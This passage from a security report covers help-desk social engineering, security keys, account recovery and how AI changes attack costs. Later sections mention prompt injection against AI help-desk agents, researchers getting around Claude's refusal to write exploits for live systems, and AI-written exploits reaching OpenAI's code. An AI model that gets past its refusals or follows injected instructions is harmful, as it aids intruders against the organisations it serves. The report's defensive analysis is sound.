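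The estimate is crude because it treats a median as an average, and an attacker who makes the calls personally has no callers to pay. But it fits the targets that callers have chosen, such as investment firms, insurers and casinos. It may also explain why many smaller companies with poor defences haven't received such a call.

This protection would weaken if calls became much cheaper or attackers got better at choosing whom to ring, because smaller companies would then be worth calling. A large company can't rely on it at all, because it is one of the few targets the calls are meant for.

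### Arrests and sentences

For years, attackers probably had little punishment to fear, because arrests were uncommon and many attackers were too young for long sentences. The Cyber Safety Review Board warned in 2023 that lighter penalties for juveniles in several countries may encourage them to offend again. It also found that police lacked money for these investigations, and that companies often did not report attacks, which made it harder to identify attackers and recover stolen money.

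The Lapsus$ case shows how little an arrest can achieve by itself. British police arrested seven young people in connection with the group in March 2022. Arion Kurtaj was on bail when he attacked Uber and Rockstar Games that September. He received an indefinite hospital order in December 2023, almost two years after the group's theft from Nvidia. A 17-year-old convicted in the same trial received an 18-month youth rehabilitation order, which involves supervision instead of custody.

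Penalties have since become heavier, at least for adults in the United States. The Twitter attackers received three and five years in prison. In August 2025 a federal court in Florida sentenced Noah Urban, a 20-year-old member of Scattered Spider, to 10 years and ordered him to pay $13 million to victims. A month later, American prosecutors accused a British teenager of taking part in about 120 intrusions, whose victims had paid at least $115 million. When so much money is available, a long sentence may not deter a teenager who thinks arrest is unlikely.

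Arrests seem to interrupt particular groups. British police arrested four people in July 2025 over the attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and the department store Harrods. Later that month, Mandiant said it had seen no new intrusions since those arrests by the cluster it links to Scattered Spider, but warned that other groups were using the same methods. Lapsus$ had also gone quiet after its members' arrests.

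The attacks as a whole continued. The Salesforce thefts took place in the same summer as the British arrests, and the calls became more frequent during 2026. When arrests disrupted ShinyHunters that autumn, other clusters began using its name.

The Com has thousands of members who can learn the same methods, so arresting a few skilled ones raises the risk for the rest but leaves them with the means to carry on. There might have been even more attacks without the arrests, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

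The Board therefore recommended reaching young people before they commit serious crimes. Britain and the Netherlands had begun programmes to steer talented teenage hackers towards legal work. The Board found nothing similar in the United States and urged Congress to consider funding prevention programmes there. A legitimate job may do more to deter a bored 15-year-old with no record than a prison sentence someone else received two years after the crime.

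## Security keys and safer account recovery

Training makes employees slightly harder to fool, but a FIDO2 security key or a passkey protects the login even when the employee believes the caller.

### How a key logs someone in

The method relies on pairs of linked numbers, called a private key and a public key. A device uses the private key to sign a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to produce one. A passkey is a login based on such a pair. It can be stored on a phone, a laptop or a security key, which is a small device that usually plugs into a USB port.

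W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard that browsers follow, begins with a one-time registration. The employee confirms with a fingerprint, PIN or touch, and the device creates a new key pair for that site alone. It keeps the private key, along with a record of the site's name, and the site's server stores the public key. Each later login works as follows:

1. The employee opens the login page, and the server sends a challenge, a fresh random string.
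2. The browser adds the address of the page that made the request and passes both to the device.
3. The device looks for a key pair that belongs to that site. If it finds one, it asks the employee to confirm.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address together, and the browser sends the result to the server.
5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

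In slightly simplified form, the device computes

signature = Sign(private key, hash(site name) ‖ hash(challenge, page address))

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data and a hash is a short fingerprint of a longer text.

WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that a device will use a key pair only for the site recorded when the pair was created. Suppose the real login page is at login.example.com and an attacker has built a perfect copy at example-login.com. In a live relay, the attacker fetches a challenge from the real server and passes it to the fake page. The browser still reports example-login.com, because that is where the page came from. The device holds no key pair for that site, so it does not sign the challenge.

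Even if a faulty device signed, the signature would contain the wrong address and the real server would reject it. The server would also reject a signature from an earlier login, because it answers an old challenge. A thief who steals the server's database gets only public keys.

Malware that controls the browser can undermine this protection, because W3C makes the browser and the device jointly responsible for restricting each key pair to its own site.

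Some passkeys stay on the device that created them, while others sync between a person's devices through a service such as iCloud Keychain or Google Password Manager. With a synced passkey, an employee who buys a new phone can get the passkey back without calling the help desk, but the cloud account then needs protection too. At Cisco in 2022, the attacker found an employee's work password in a personal Google account, and NIST warns that attackers may also obtain passkeys from a syncing service.

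### Twilio and Cloudflare, July 2022

The best public test of security keys came when attackers sent similar text messages to employees of two American internet companies in the same month. The companies were Twilio, which handles texts and calls for other businesses, and Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack. The texts linked to copies of each company's Okta login page, and employees at both companies entered their passwords.

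According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees from mid-July. They posed as the IT department and often said that a password had expired or a work schedule had changed. They used the logins they stole to open internal administrative tools. Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August and saw the last unauthorised activity on 9 August.

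Twilio first counted about 125 affected customers but eventually raised the figure to 209. The attackers also registered extra devices on the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes.

The harm spread to people who had never dealt with Twilio directly. The messaging app Signal used Twilio to send the text codes that confirm a user's phone number. Signal's *Twilio Incident* explains that the attackers could have tried to register about 1,900 users' numbers on another device. They searched for three numbers, and the owner of one reported that somebody had re-registered their account. The attackers did not get old messages, which Signal keeps only on the user's device.

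Cloudflare (2022) reported that at least 76 of its employees received texts linking to a fake login page within a minute on 20 July. The attackers had registered the page's domain less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to catch it. Three employees entered their passwords. The page immediately sent these to the attackers and then asked for a one-time code, but Cloudflare used FIDO2 keys instead of codes. It had given every employee a key and required it for every application.

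Cloudflare's logs show that the attackers entered correct passwords but failed at the security key check. This is much stronger evidence that the keys stopped them than the difference in outcomes between the companies, because Cloudflare's fast response would have limited the damage even without the keys. Its employees began reporting the texts almost at once, and its security team warned the whole company within 10 minutes.

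Twilio did not say which second authentication factor its deceived employees had used, but researchers found that the wider campaign collected one-time codes along with passwords. Twilio later gave FIDO2 keys to all its staff.

Cloudflare sells several of the products it credited with protecting it, so it had a commercial reason to publish this account. It also wrote that, "like Google", it had seen no successful phishing attacks since it introduced security keys. Three years later, Google lost Salesforce data in a campaign based mainly on malicious apps, which security keys do not stop.

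### How far companies have got

Microsoft has moved almost all of its own staff to phishing-resistant MFA. In April 2025, 92% of its employees' productivity accounts used it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) repeats a November 2025 figure of 99.6% of users and devices, and its *Securing our future* (2026) gives 99.97% of user and device pairs in July 2026. The figures count slightly different things, but coverage has clearly risen. By the latest figure, an attacker would have to find the 30 pairs in every 100,000 that lack this protection.

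Most companies still rely mainly on passwords. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, commissioned a survey in April 2026 of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (FIDO Alliance, 2026) reports that 68% had deployed passkeys for staff, were deploying them or were running a pilot, but only 30% said employees mostly logged in with one. Another 57% said employees still mostly used a password, either alone or with a code or an approval prompt.

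Okta can measure use directly because it handles its customers' logins. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) found that 14.0% of these customers' workforce users logged in with a phishing-resistant method in January 2025, up from 8.6% a year earlier. About 93% still used a password. These figures are compatible with the survey, which took place 15 months later and counted organisations instead of people. For example, a company with 50,000 staff can report a pilot that covers only 200 of them.

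Changing the default sign-in method may achieve more than years of advice. Microsoft (2026) announced that from 1 September it would begin making passkeys the default in Entra, its identity provider, and prompt users of text and voice codes to register one. On 1 February 2027 it will stop delivering those codes itself, and companies that still want them will have to buy the service from a telecoms partner. After that date, anyone who uses text or voice codes must register a passkey before signing in, and companies cannot opt out.

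In the meantime, the move to passkeys makes callers more believable when they use their favourite pretext, that the employee must set up a passkey, because the employee may have seen a genuine prompt about it that morning.

### What a key leaves open

A passkey protects an account only if the company stops accepting weaker logins for it. If the account also accepts text codes, an attacker can bypass the passkey by choosing that option and relaying the code. Petri's *Passkeys Aren’t Enough* warns that default settings in Entra often allow weaker logins than companies realise. Entra itself used to create this problem by requiring users to set up another method, such as text codes, before they could add a passkey. Microsoft scheduled a rollout removing that requirement to begin in November 2026, according to EntraDiff's *Users can register a passkey or passwordless sign-in* (2026).

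The key's job also ends once the login succeeds, so it does not protect against a stolen session token.

Device-code attacks get past a key because they take place on the genuine site, where the key's signature is valid.

NIST notes that the token an app receives may stay valid long after the employee has logged out, so the company has to cancel a malicious app's access separately. The company can also block device-code logins for staff who don't need them and require an administrator to approve new apps.

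A key also does little against remote control of the employee's computer, which the attackers who texted Cloudflare employees had prepared to use. After the code page, their site downloaded an installer for AnyDesk, a remote-control program. No Cloudflare employee reached that step, and the company said its security software would have blocked the installation.

An intruder on an employee's computer may also be able to use a security key left plugged into it, which NIST lists as a threat. A key that needs a touch for each login makes this harder, but a caller who has already persuaded someone to install a program can probably persuade them to touch a key.

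As for employees who sell their access, NIST concedes that login technology can do "virtually nothing" about a user who helps the attacker.

### When an employee loses the key

The help desk reset is the most serious gap, because real employees need it regularly. If a company has 10,000 staff and one in 20 loses or replaces a device each year without having a spare, the help desk receives 500 requests a year. *The Future of Identity* (Farooque, 2026), a Microsoft post about its own replacement for help desk calls, describes the human agent as often the easiest way in for an attacker.

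Companies seem less worried. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 89% of organisations were confident they could restore an employee's access after a lost passkey. But the question was about restoring access for real employees, so even an organisation whose help desk resets any account on request, including for an impostor, could say it was confident.

A company can check a reset request in several ways:

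| Check | Cost to staff | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Second key issued in advance | An extra key each, but no call | The employee loses both keys, or has left the spare at home |
| Call back to a number on file | A few minutes | The phone is missing, or an attacker controls the number |
| Manager's approval | A few minutes, or longer if the manager is away | The manager approves without speaking to the employee |
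| Identity document, by video or face scan | A long call, or a fee for each automated check | The attacker has a convincing forgery |
| Visit in person | Travel and lost hours | Remote staff can't easily come, and a badge can be fake |
| Waiting period | A day or more without normal access | The real employee misses the warning |

#### A spare key

A second key is the best of these options for most staff, because an employee who loses one can log in with the spare and register a replacement. Nobody has to judge whether a caller is genuine. NIST tells organisations to encourage users to keep at least two separate ways of logging in, so that fewer of them need recovery. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 41% of the organisations that felt confident about recovery named extra devices or credentials as a reason.

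Someone who has lost every way of signing in may need a new key by post. W3C gives the example of an employer that mails a key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN by another route, so a thief would need to intercept both.

#### Callbacks and approvals

A callback defeats an impostor who has only done some research, because the real employee answers the phone. This works only if the agent takes the number from a record that callers can't alter. According to Clorox's complaint, its attacker had the help desk change the phone number on an account, which would have sent any later callback to the attacker. Callbacks also work poorly for passkey recovery, because the employee may have lost the phone that the agent needs to call.

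NIST would not accept a callback alone for an account that normally requires two proofs. For most such accounts, the user must do one of the following:

- supply two recovery codes that arrived or were stored in different ways;
- supply one code and use a proof that still works, such as a remembered password;
- repeat the original identity check.

Requiring different methods makes it harder for an impostor to pass both checks. An impostor with a 10% chance of passing each of two unrelated checks has a 1% chance of passing both. If both checks depend on the same phone number, a single SIM swap defeats both, so the second adds almost no protection.

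NIST's closest equivalent to a manager's approval is a trusted contact. The user names this person in advance, which prevents an attacker from suggesting a fake "manager" during the call. NIST also allows an extra 24 hours for the contact to reach the user. The extra time is useful because a manager who gets an approval request between meetings may accept it as carelessly as a login prompt. It is much safer to require the manager to speak to the employee and recognise them.

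#### Identity documents

Nametag's *Okta Password and MFA Resets* reports that Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, recommends checking a person visually before a reset. It puts the cost of a video call at $162 or more. Nametag sells identity checks, so it has reason to choose a high figure. Even at that price, the 500 resets in the example would cost $81,000 a year, a tiny fraction of what Clorox says it spent on repairs.

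Microsoft has offered automated account recovery to all Entra customers with the right licence since May 2026. Patel (2025) describes the process in *Synced passkeys and high assurance account recovery*. The employee chooses "Recover my account" on the login page and submits a passport, driving licence or similar document to an outside verification company. Software compares a live selfie with the photo on the document. Entra then compares details such as the name and address with the employer's staff records, and the employee can register a new passkey. The employer pays a fee for each document check and may pay another for the face check.

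This improves security because there is no helpful agent for an attacker to deceive. One customer, the security company Inspark, reported a 72% fall in its service desk's recovery costs, though the post gives no details of how Inspark calculated it.

In Patel's description, the software compares the selfie with the document's photo, not with a picture the employer already holds, so a forgery with the employee's name and the attacker's face could pass if the verification company failed to spot it. Comparing the caller with their staff badge photo would prevent this, although deepfakes threaten any check that relies on a camera.

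Okta verifies its own employees' identities when they recover their accounts and when they first enrol (Girardin, 2025, *Building Confidence in Support Comms with Caller Verify at Okta*).

#### Visits and delays

Having to visit an office to recover an account is inconvenient for an employee but a much greater obstacle for an attacker in another country. IDPro, a professional body for people who manage logins, accepts that checks in the physical world are open to fraud but considers them much harder to attack on a large scale. A criminal can phone 50 help desks in a week, but few would visit 50 offices and show their face to a guard. Staff who work far from any office would need a trusted local alternative.

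A waiting period gives the real employee time to object. It works only if they see the recovery notice, so NIST requires the notice to go to every electronic address on file. At least one address should be outside the company's systems, in case an intruder controls the work mailbox.

If all 500 resets a year required a one-day wait, staff could lose up to 500 working days, more than two full-time employees work in a year. The company could reduce this loss by giving staff limited access while they wait, perhaps to email but not to customer records or source code.

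#### Limiting what an agent can give away

However good the checks are, a help desk agent will sometimes believe an impostor, so the company should also limit the damage from that mistake. In *Account Recovery, without Password Resets*, Winterford (2025) proposes that Okta's customers take away the help desk's power to reset passwords and MFA. After checking the caller, the agent would issue a temporary access code instead. The company could make the code expire within minutes, and accept it only from certain places, from a managed computer, or together with another proof of identity already registered on the account.

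Under the strictest settings, an impostor who fooled the help desk agent would still need the employee's laptop and a second proof of identity. The Clorox caller needed only the agent's agreement, so these settings would have stopped that attack. They would also lock out a real employee who had lost both laptop and security key, so the company needs one of the slower checks for such cases.

Attackers can also exploit the self-service tools that replace help-desk agents. Okta warns that an attacker can start a self-service reset while on the phone to the employee, who then reads out a code or approves a prompt. It suggests requiring further proof of identity and allowing resets only from trusted networks, but says this would not stop a determined attacker. Security questions are even weaker, and Microsoft will stop accepting them for Entra password resets from January 2027.

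The most expensive checks are worth using for administrators, because there are few of them and their accounts can reset everyone else's. A company with 20 identity administrators could give each of them three keys, keep one of the three in a safe, and require a visit in person if all three go missing. If one in 20 administrators lost a key each year, the company would need about one visit a year without the spares, and fewer with them.

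## How AI changes the cost of deception and of software exploits

AI can make attacks cheaper by speeding up preparation, lowering the price of each attempt or raising the chance of success. All three apply to deceptive phone calls as well as software exploits. The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns exploits, while the most successful phone attackers seem to have worked without AI.

### What AI could change about a phone call

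Researching staff is probably the easiest part of the attack to automate. A caller needs to know who manages whom, who has just joined and which systems employees use. A language model could collect these details from public pages for hundreds of employees in the time a person might take to cover a few.

The calls themselves cost more, at $25,000 to $50,000 per success on the earlier estimate for paid callers. If an AI agent could hold the conversation for $5, each success would cost $250 at the same 2% success rate, or $1,000 if the agent were only a quarter as convincing as a person. The $5 is invented, but an AI caller could clearly be much less persuasive than a human and still be worth using. Smaller companies would then lose the protection that the price of human callers gives them.

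Voice cloning, which copies a person's voice from recordings, helps an attacker only if the listener knows the voice. An agent at a large help desk usually doesn't, so the attacker's own voice works about as well. A clone is more useful against an executive's assistant, or against a manager whom the help desk has asked to confirm the caller's identity by voice. Executives' voices are easy to clone if recordings of their speeches are public.

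Deepfake video threatens identity checks that rely on recognising a face. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Those attackers wanted a payment rather than a login, but the same technique could fool a help desk that verifies callers by video.

AI could also let attackers make these calls in more countries. With an agent fluent in many languages, they would not need to recruit someone like the Dutch speaker who phoned Odido.

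### Why the best callers have not needed it

Whittaker, who bases his reporting partly on what hacking groups have told him, wrote in September 2026 that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI, though he thinks AI may make such attacks easier for less skilled people in future. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and blames most successful intrusions on basic human and systemic failures.

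This may be because a less convincing AI could lose a crew more in ransoms than it saved by replacing human callers. On the rough estimate given earlier, a successful call to a large company brings in about $230,000, even allowing for victims who refuse to pay. Replacing the callers would save at most $50,000 of that. If the AI were a quarter less convincing, the crew would lose about $57,500 in ransoms for every 50 calls. A crew with a limited list of rich targets therefore has good reason to keep its best talkers. Someone who can't talk convincingly, or can't afford to hire anyone who can, has more to gain from AI.

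Neither source rules out less visible uses of AI. An investigator relying on an employee's account of a call can't tell whether the caller was reading notes an AI model had prepared.

Attackers use AI once they are inside an organisation. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals logins and checks the victim's computer for AI command-line tools. If it finds any, it uses prepared prompts to make them search for configuration files, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a model.

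### AI at the help desk

A company could have an AI agent handle password resets instead of a person who might feel sorry for a caller or want to end a long call. But attackers can try prompt injection, which means giving the AI text that makes it follow their instructions instead of its owner's. Mandiant's testers now use this technique in exercises against clients.

Attackers may also find it easier to practise on an AI agent than on a person. An employee who gets a strange call may warn a colleague, but a poorly monitored chatbot could receive hundreds of attempts without anyone noticing. Wording that worked at one company might then work at others that use the same product.

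The safest arrangement is to limit what the AI agent can do. If it can start an identity check but can't issue a login, an attacker gains little by persuading it. Okta's support tool limited its human users in a similar way in 2022.

Another option is software that tries to detect synthetic speech. As with a suspicious human agent, most of the people it stopped would be real employees. If it wrongly flagged 1% of real voices, it would flag about 100 of every 10,000 genuine requests. A company could accept that if flagged callers only had to go through a stricter check.

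Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would have passed the man who phoned Odido, because he used his own voice. Comparing a caller's voice with recordings of the real employee would catch an impostor using their own voice, but the company would have to collect the recordings, and a good clone might still pass.

### From a forum picture to OpenAI's code

In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron, got into OpenAI's internal code without deceiving or paying any of its employees. As they describe in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), they used Anthropic's Claude to help exploit the first of two flaws.

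That flaw was in libheif, a library that opens images in a format iPhones use. OpenAI's public help forum runs on software called Discourse, which passed uploaded images in that format to libheif. A specially made image could give an attacker control of the forum's server. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* that the flaw and its fix had been public since 19 May, 67 days before the attack, but Debian, the operating system in Discourse's software package, still supplied vulnerable versions.

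The second flaw was OpenAI's own. The forum let people sign in with their OpenAI accounts, and an attacker who controlled the forum could use that link to take over those people's accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The victims didn't have to click on anything, and a security key would probably not have helped, because the attack didn't involve the employee logging in again.

The attack took less than 72 hours. Times are in universal time where the researchers give them:

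- **23 July:** The researchers began examining how Discourse handles images. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the installed copy of libheif lacked some security fixes.
- **24 July, evening:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which wrote a working exploit for a test system in about three hours.
- **25 July, 05:00–06:00:** The researchers gained administrator access to the forum.
- **25 July, 08:00–10:00:** They reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.
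- **25 July, 13:30–15:30:** They entered employees' accounts, proved that they could reach internal code, and stopped.
- **25 July, 22:49:** OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part.
- **28 July:** Discourse published a warning and instructions for installing its fix.

The details about Opus 5 come from *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026). The older model's exploit had worked only with a standard memory protection switched off, and it was still unreliable against Discourse's real settings after several sessions. Claude refused to write exploits for use against live systems, but the researchers got around this.

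#### What the researchers reached

The researchers say they took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes access to one employee's account, which was connected to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. Both can be true if the researchers used only one of the accounts for their proof. They made that employee's Codex open a pull request, a proposed code change, in OpenAI's main internal repository.

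According to Trent, the proposal concerned a documentation file, and the researchers chose not to read any source code, although they had access to it. They also say they could in theory have reached other services connected to the accounts, such as Slack and email, but they don't claim to have opened them.

CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* describes researchers taking over ChatGPT users' accounts, although the headline could suggest an attack on the chatbot itself. The damage the researchers could have done depended on what those users had connected to their accounts.

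Trent argues that OpenAI's sign-in design was the more serious failure. The design meant that a flaw in an image library OpenAI did not write could lead to private code, rather than only to control of a public forum. As in a successful help desk call, the intruder ends up acting as a real employee.

#### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI fixed its flaw about 14 hours after the first report and paid the researchers $6,500 on 1 September. It said that its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing of the forum, which Discourse hosts, and that it was paying only for the flaw on its own side. A company can't easily authorise strangers to attack its supplier's servers. But criminals don't follow bounty rules, so someone has to test the connection between the company's systems and the supplier's.

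On 6 November, OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron to test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Four days earlier, OpenAI had said that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems.

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI also raised its bounties, with up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. That is about 26 times the $6,500 Hacktron received, though a similar discovery might not qualify for the maximum. Trent considers Hacktron's payment far too little for access that a hostile buyer would have valued much more highly. A bounty can motivate honest researchers without matching a criminal's offer, but it must make months of work worthwhile.

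### The price of a working exploit

The attack on OpenAI was part of a wider project. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* lists Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise among the other services and products exposed through similar image flaws. Trent puts the whole project's AI usage cost at under $3,000. He also relays Hacktron's report that only Shopify noticed the testing, although it involved thousands of malformed images and crashed the programs that processed them.

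Two other Hacktron projects had similarly low costs. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* describes an exploit that Claude Opus wrote for the outdated version of Chrome inside the chat app Discord. The AI usage cost $2,283, and the work took about 20 hours of human help. At an assumed $100 an hour for that help, the total would be roughly $4,300. *Breaking into PostHog* describes how Jaiswal used Claude to write an exploit for another known browser flaw and reached the live database of PostHog, a company whose services Hacktron uses.

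These prices aren't comparable with what brokers offer for an iPhone zero-day, because Claude was working with flaws that already had fixes. But AI lets attackers exploit a flaw sooner when a company is slow to install the fix.

Skilled people still account for most of the cost. The three specialists who broke into OpenAI chose the target, worked out how its systems fitted together, built a test system and found the sign-in flaw. If each of them had spent a month on this at $100 an hour, their labour would have cost about $48,000, or 16 times the AI bill. The break-in was therefore harder than Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan, suggested. He told TechCrunch that anyone could break into a company like OpenAI with tools that cost $200 a month, according to Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*.

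On those assumptions, the project cost about as much as the paid calls behind one successful phone attack. Callers have to start again with each employee, but researchers can adapt much of their work on a shared library to other companies that use it, so an exploit's cost per victim falls as the number of victims grows.

The price of an exploit also depends heavily on the model. Willison quotes results from ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit real flaws under controlled conditions. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times, while every other combination of model and agent software succeeded fewer than 15 times. A small improvement in a model can evidently make a nearly impossible exploit routine, as Hacktron found overnight.

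The research group Epoch AI says restrictions on the strongest models have probably helped defenders so far. It cites estimates that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of restricted-weight models from four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI is unsure whether that gap applies to the newest models, which improved unusually fast. If it does, defenders have only a few months to fix the vulnerabilities the best models can find before attackers can run something similar without supervision.

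### Whether exploits are displacing deception

As AI makes software exploits cheaper, some criminals should switch to them from phone scams, but the figures for late 2026 don't yet show a large shift. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) compares the number of software flaws published with the number added to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Publications passed 70,000 by the end of September, up 105% in a year. Additions to the catalogue rose by 37%, after a 30% rise the year before. The ratio of additions to publications therefore fell by about a third.

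Rosendahl concludes that finding flaws is different from exploiting them. Many of the new discoveries come from people trying to fix software, and attackers need only a few flaws that work well. About a third of the exploited flaws dated from 2025 or earlier. Among those published in 2026, 29% entered the catalogue the day they were published, only two percentage points more than in 2025.

However, the catalogue is a weak guide to the number of intrusions. It lists a flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000, and only after somebody notices. AI could cause many more break-ins through flaws already listed without adding any entries.

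Attackers were also quick to exploit flaws before the latest models arrived. Kutscher reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw in Mandiant's 2025 data was about minus seven days, meaning exploitation began on average a week before the fix came out. This doesn't contradict Rosendahl, because a few flaws secretly exploited for months can greatly lower the average.

Hackread reported in April 2026 that a lone hacker had used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to take hundreds of millions of records from nine Mexican government agencies. AI agents can also break in without a criminal directing them. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI's models got into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a security evaluation, using both unknown flaws and logins to user accounts.

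Deception has kept pace with software exploits so far. Between July and September, slightly more of Cisco Talos's cases still involved deception than exploits, and Unit 42 saw calls from fake IT staff become much more frequent around August. Two quarters of data are too little to settle the trend.

If exploits become far more common, deception's share of cases could fall even if just as many employees are deceived. For example, if exploits doubled in Mandiant's 2025 figures and nothing else changed, voice and email phishing would fall from 17% to 13% of cases. That drop would not be a good reason for a company to spend less on its help desk.

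Exploits are also a poor substitute for many of the phone calls attackers now make to employees and help desks, because those calls are aimed at files in cloud services. An attacker may use an AI model to find a flaw in such a service, but the provider can search for the same flaw with the same models and more access to the code. An employee's login is useful to an attacker no matter how secure the code is.

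In the long run, the balance between exploits and deception depends on how fast companies install fixes. Brockman, who as OpenAI's president has an interest in selling AI to defenders, argues that the same abilities could make the internet more secure than ever if companies act quickly. The libheif case suggests that finding flaws may be easier than distributing fixes, because a public fix took more than two months to pass through two other organisations' software and still had not reached OpenAI's forum. If companies shorten that delay, exploits will become scarcer and more expensive again, and criminals will have more reason to phone the help desk.

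## What this means for large, fast-hiring AI developers

The developers of the most capable AI models have files valuable enough to justify an attacker's effort on a single victim. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are enough to run a copy of it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief could remove its safeguards and pass it on. These companies have also hired so fast that many of their employees are new.

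### Thousands of new colleagues

Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. Even if nobody left, 82% of the September workforce had joined within the previous 21 months. At a steady growth rate, headcount would have doubled about every eight and a half months.

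OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people in March 2026 to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Fortune (2026). *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* (Business Chief) puts this at about 12 hires a day, or 17 per working day. OpenAI and Anthropic were both small until recently. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) lists 300 employees at Anthropic and 770 at OpenAI, apparently in late 2023. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI are parts of larger companies, whose total headcounts don't show how many people work on frontier models.

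When a company hires quickly, an impostor posing as a new employee stands out less. A help desk agent at a company that rarely hires has some reason to question an unfamiliar caller who has never managed to log in. If 17 people start every working day, the agent will get such calls regularly, and nearly all of them will be genuine.

Alerts on new MFA devices also become less useful. If each new starter registers two security keys and a phone, the logs gain about 50 devices a day, not counting replacements. The security team could ignore registrations by people in their first week, but new starters would then be the best people for attackers to impersonate.

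New recruits are also easier to fool, as Tóth and colleagues found in their European training study. If established staff fall for 2% of calls and new recruits for 6%, an attacker needs 35 calls to established staff for an even chance of at least one success, but only 12 to new recruits.

Attackers can often find newcomers online, because people announce new jobs. Researchers are even more visible, because their names appear on papers, often next to the model or method they worked on, and many give talks or interviews. The Twitter attackers had to read internal web pages to find out whose accounts they needed. A caller targeting an AI developer could learn much of this from published papers.

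These companies can check employees' identities in person more easily than a retailer with 50,000 users in hundreds of shops can. OpenAI has more than a million square feet of offices in San Francisco, so many of its employees could show a badge there when they lose a security key.

### Applicants with false identities

A fake applicant doesn't need to deceive the help desk, because the company itself issues the login, the laptop and the security key.

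North Korean IT workers are the best-documented example. The applicant typically uses a stolen identity, passes remote interviews and asks the employer to send the laptop to an address in the expected country. An accomplice there keeps it running while the worker controls it from abroad. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, who hosted such laptops at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said the scheme had reached 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million.

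KnowBe4, a security company that sells training against social engineering, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a stolen American identity to pass four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 noticed malware on his new laptop soon after it arrived and cut the laptop off within about 25 minutes. He was caught because of the malware, so a more patient worker might have gone undetected for much longer.

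AI has made it easier for fraudulent applicants to get and keep jobs. In its August 2025 report on misuse, Anthropic described North Korean operatives who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once large American technology companies had hired them.

No leading AI developer appears to have publicly reported hiring one of these North Korean workers. But Mandiant's investigations suggest that the risk is real, since most of the insider cases it saw in 2025 involved them. The risk also grows with the number of hires. If one hire in 1,000 were an impostor, a company making 3,500 hires would have a 97% chance of employing at least one.

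Most of these workers seem to be trying to earn wages for the regime, so a company might employ one for months without losing any data. But they hold valid accounts and answer to a government that could ask them to steal data. An employer can make the scheme much harder by comparing the new employee with an identity document and a recording of the interview, then handing over the laptop and security key in person. Contractors are harder to check this way because another company usually hires them.

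### What attackers have tried so far

No public report describes anyone stealing a frontier model's weights by deceiving an employee. Spies rarely disclose their thefts and companies don't always discover them, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Public reports do describe attempts to deceive staff, thefts of smaller secrets and misuse of contractors' access.

In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected was based in China, which it called SweetSpecter, had sent phishing emails to its employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file that supposedly described it. Opening the file would have installed malware that could take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails from reaching employees' work inboxes, but the group had also written to their personal addresses, where a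 company's filters don't apply.

*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. How they got in is not public, so the case can't be counted as social engineering.

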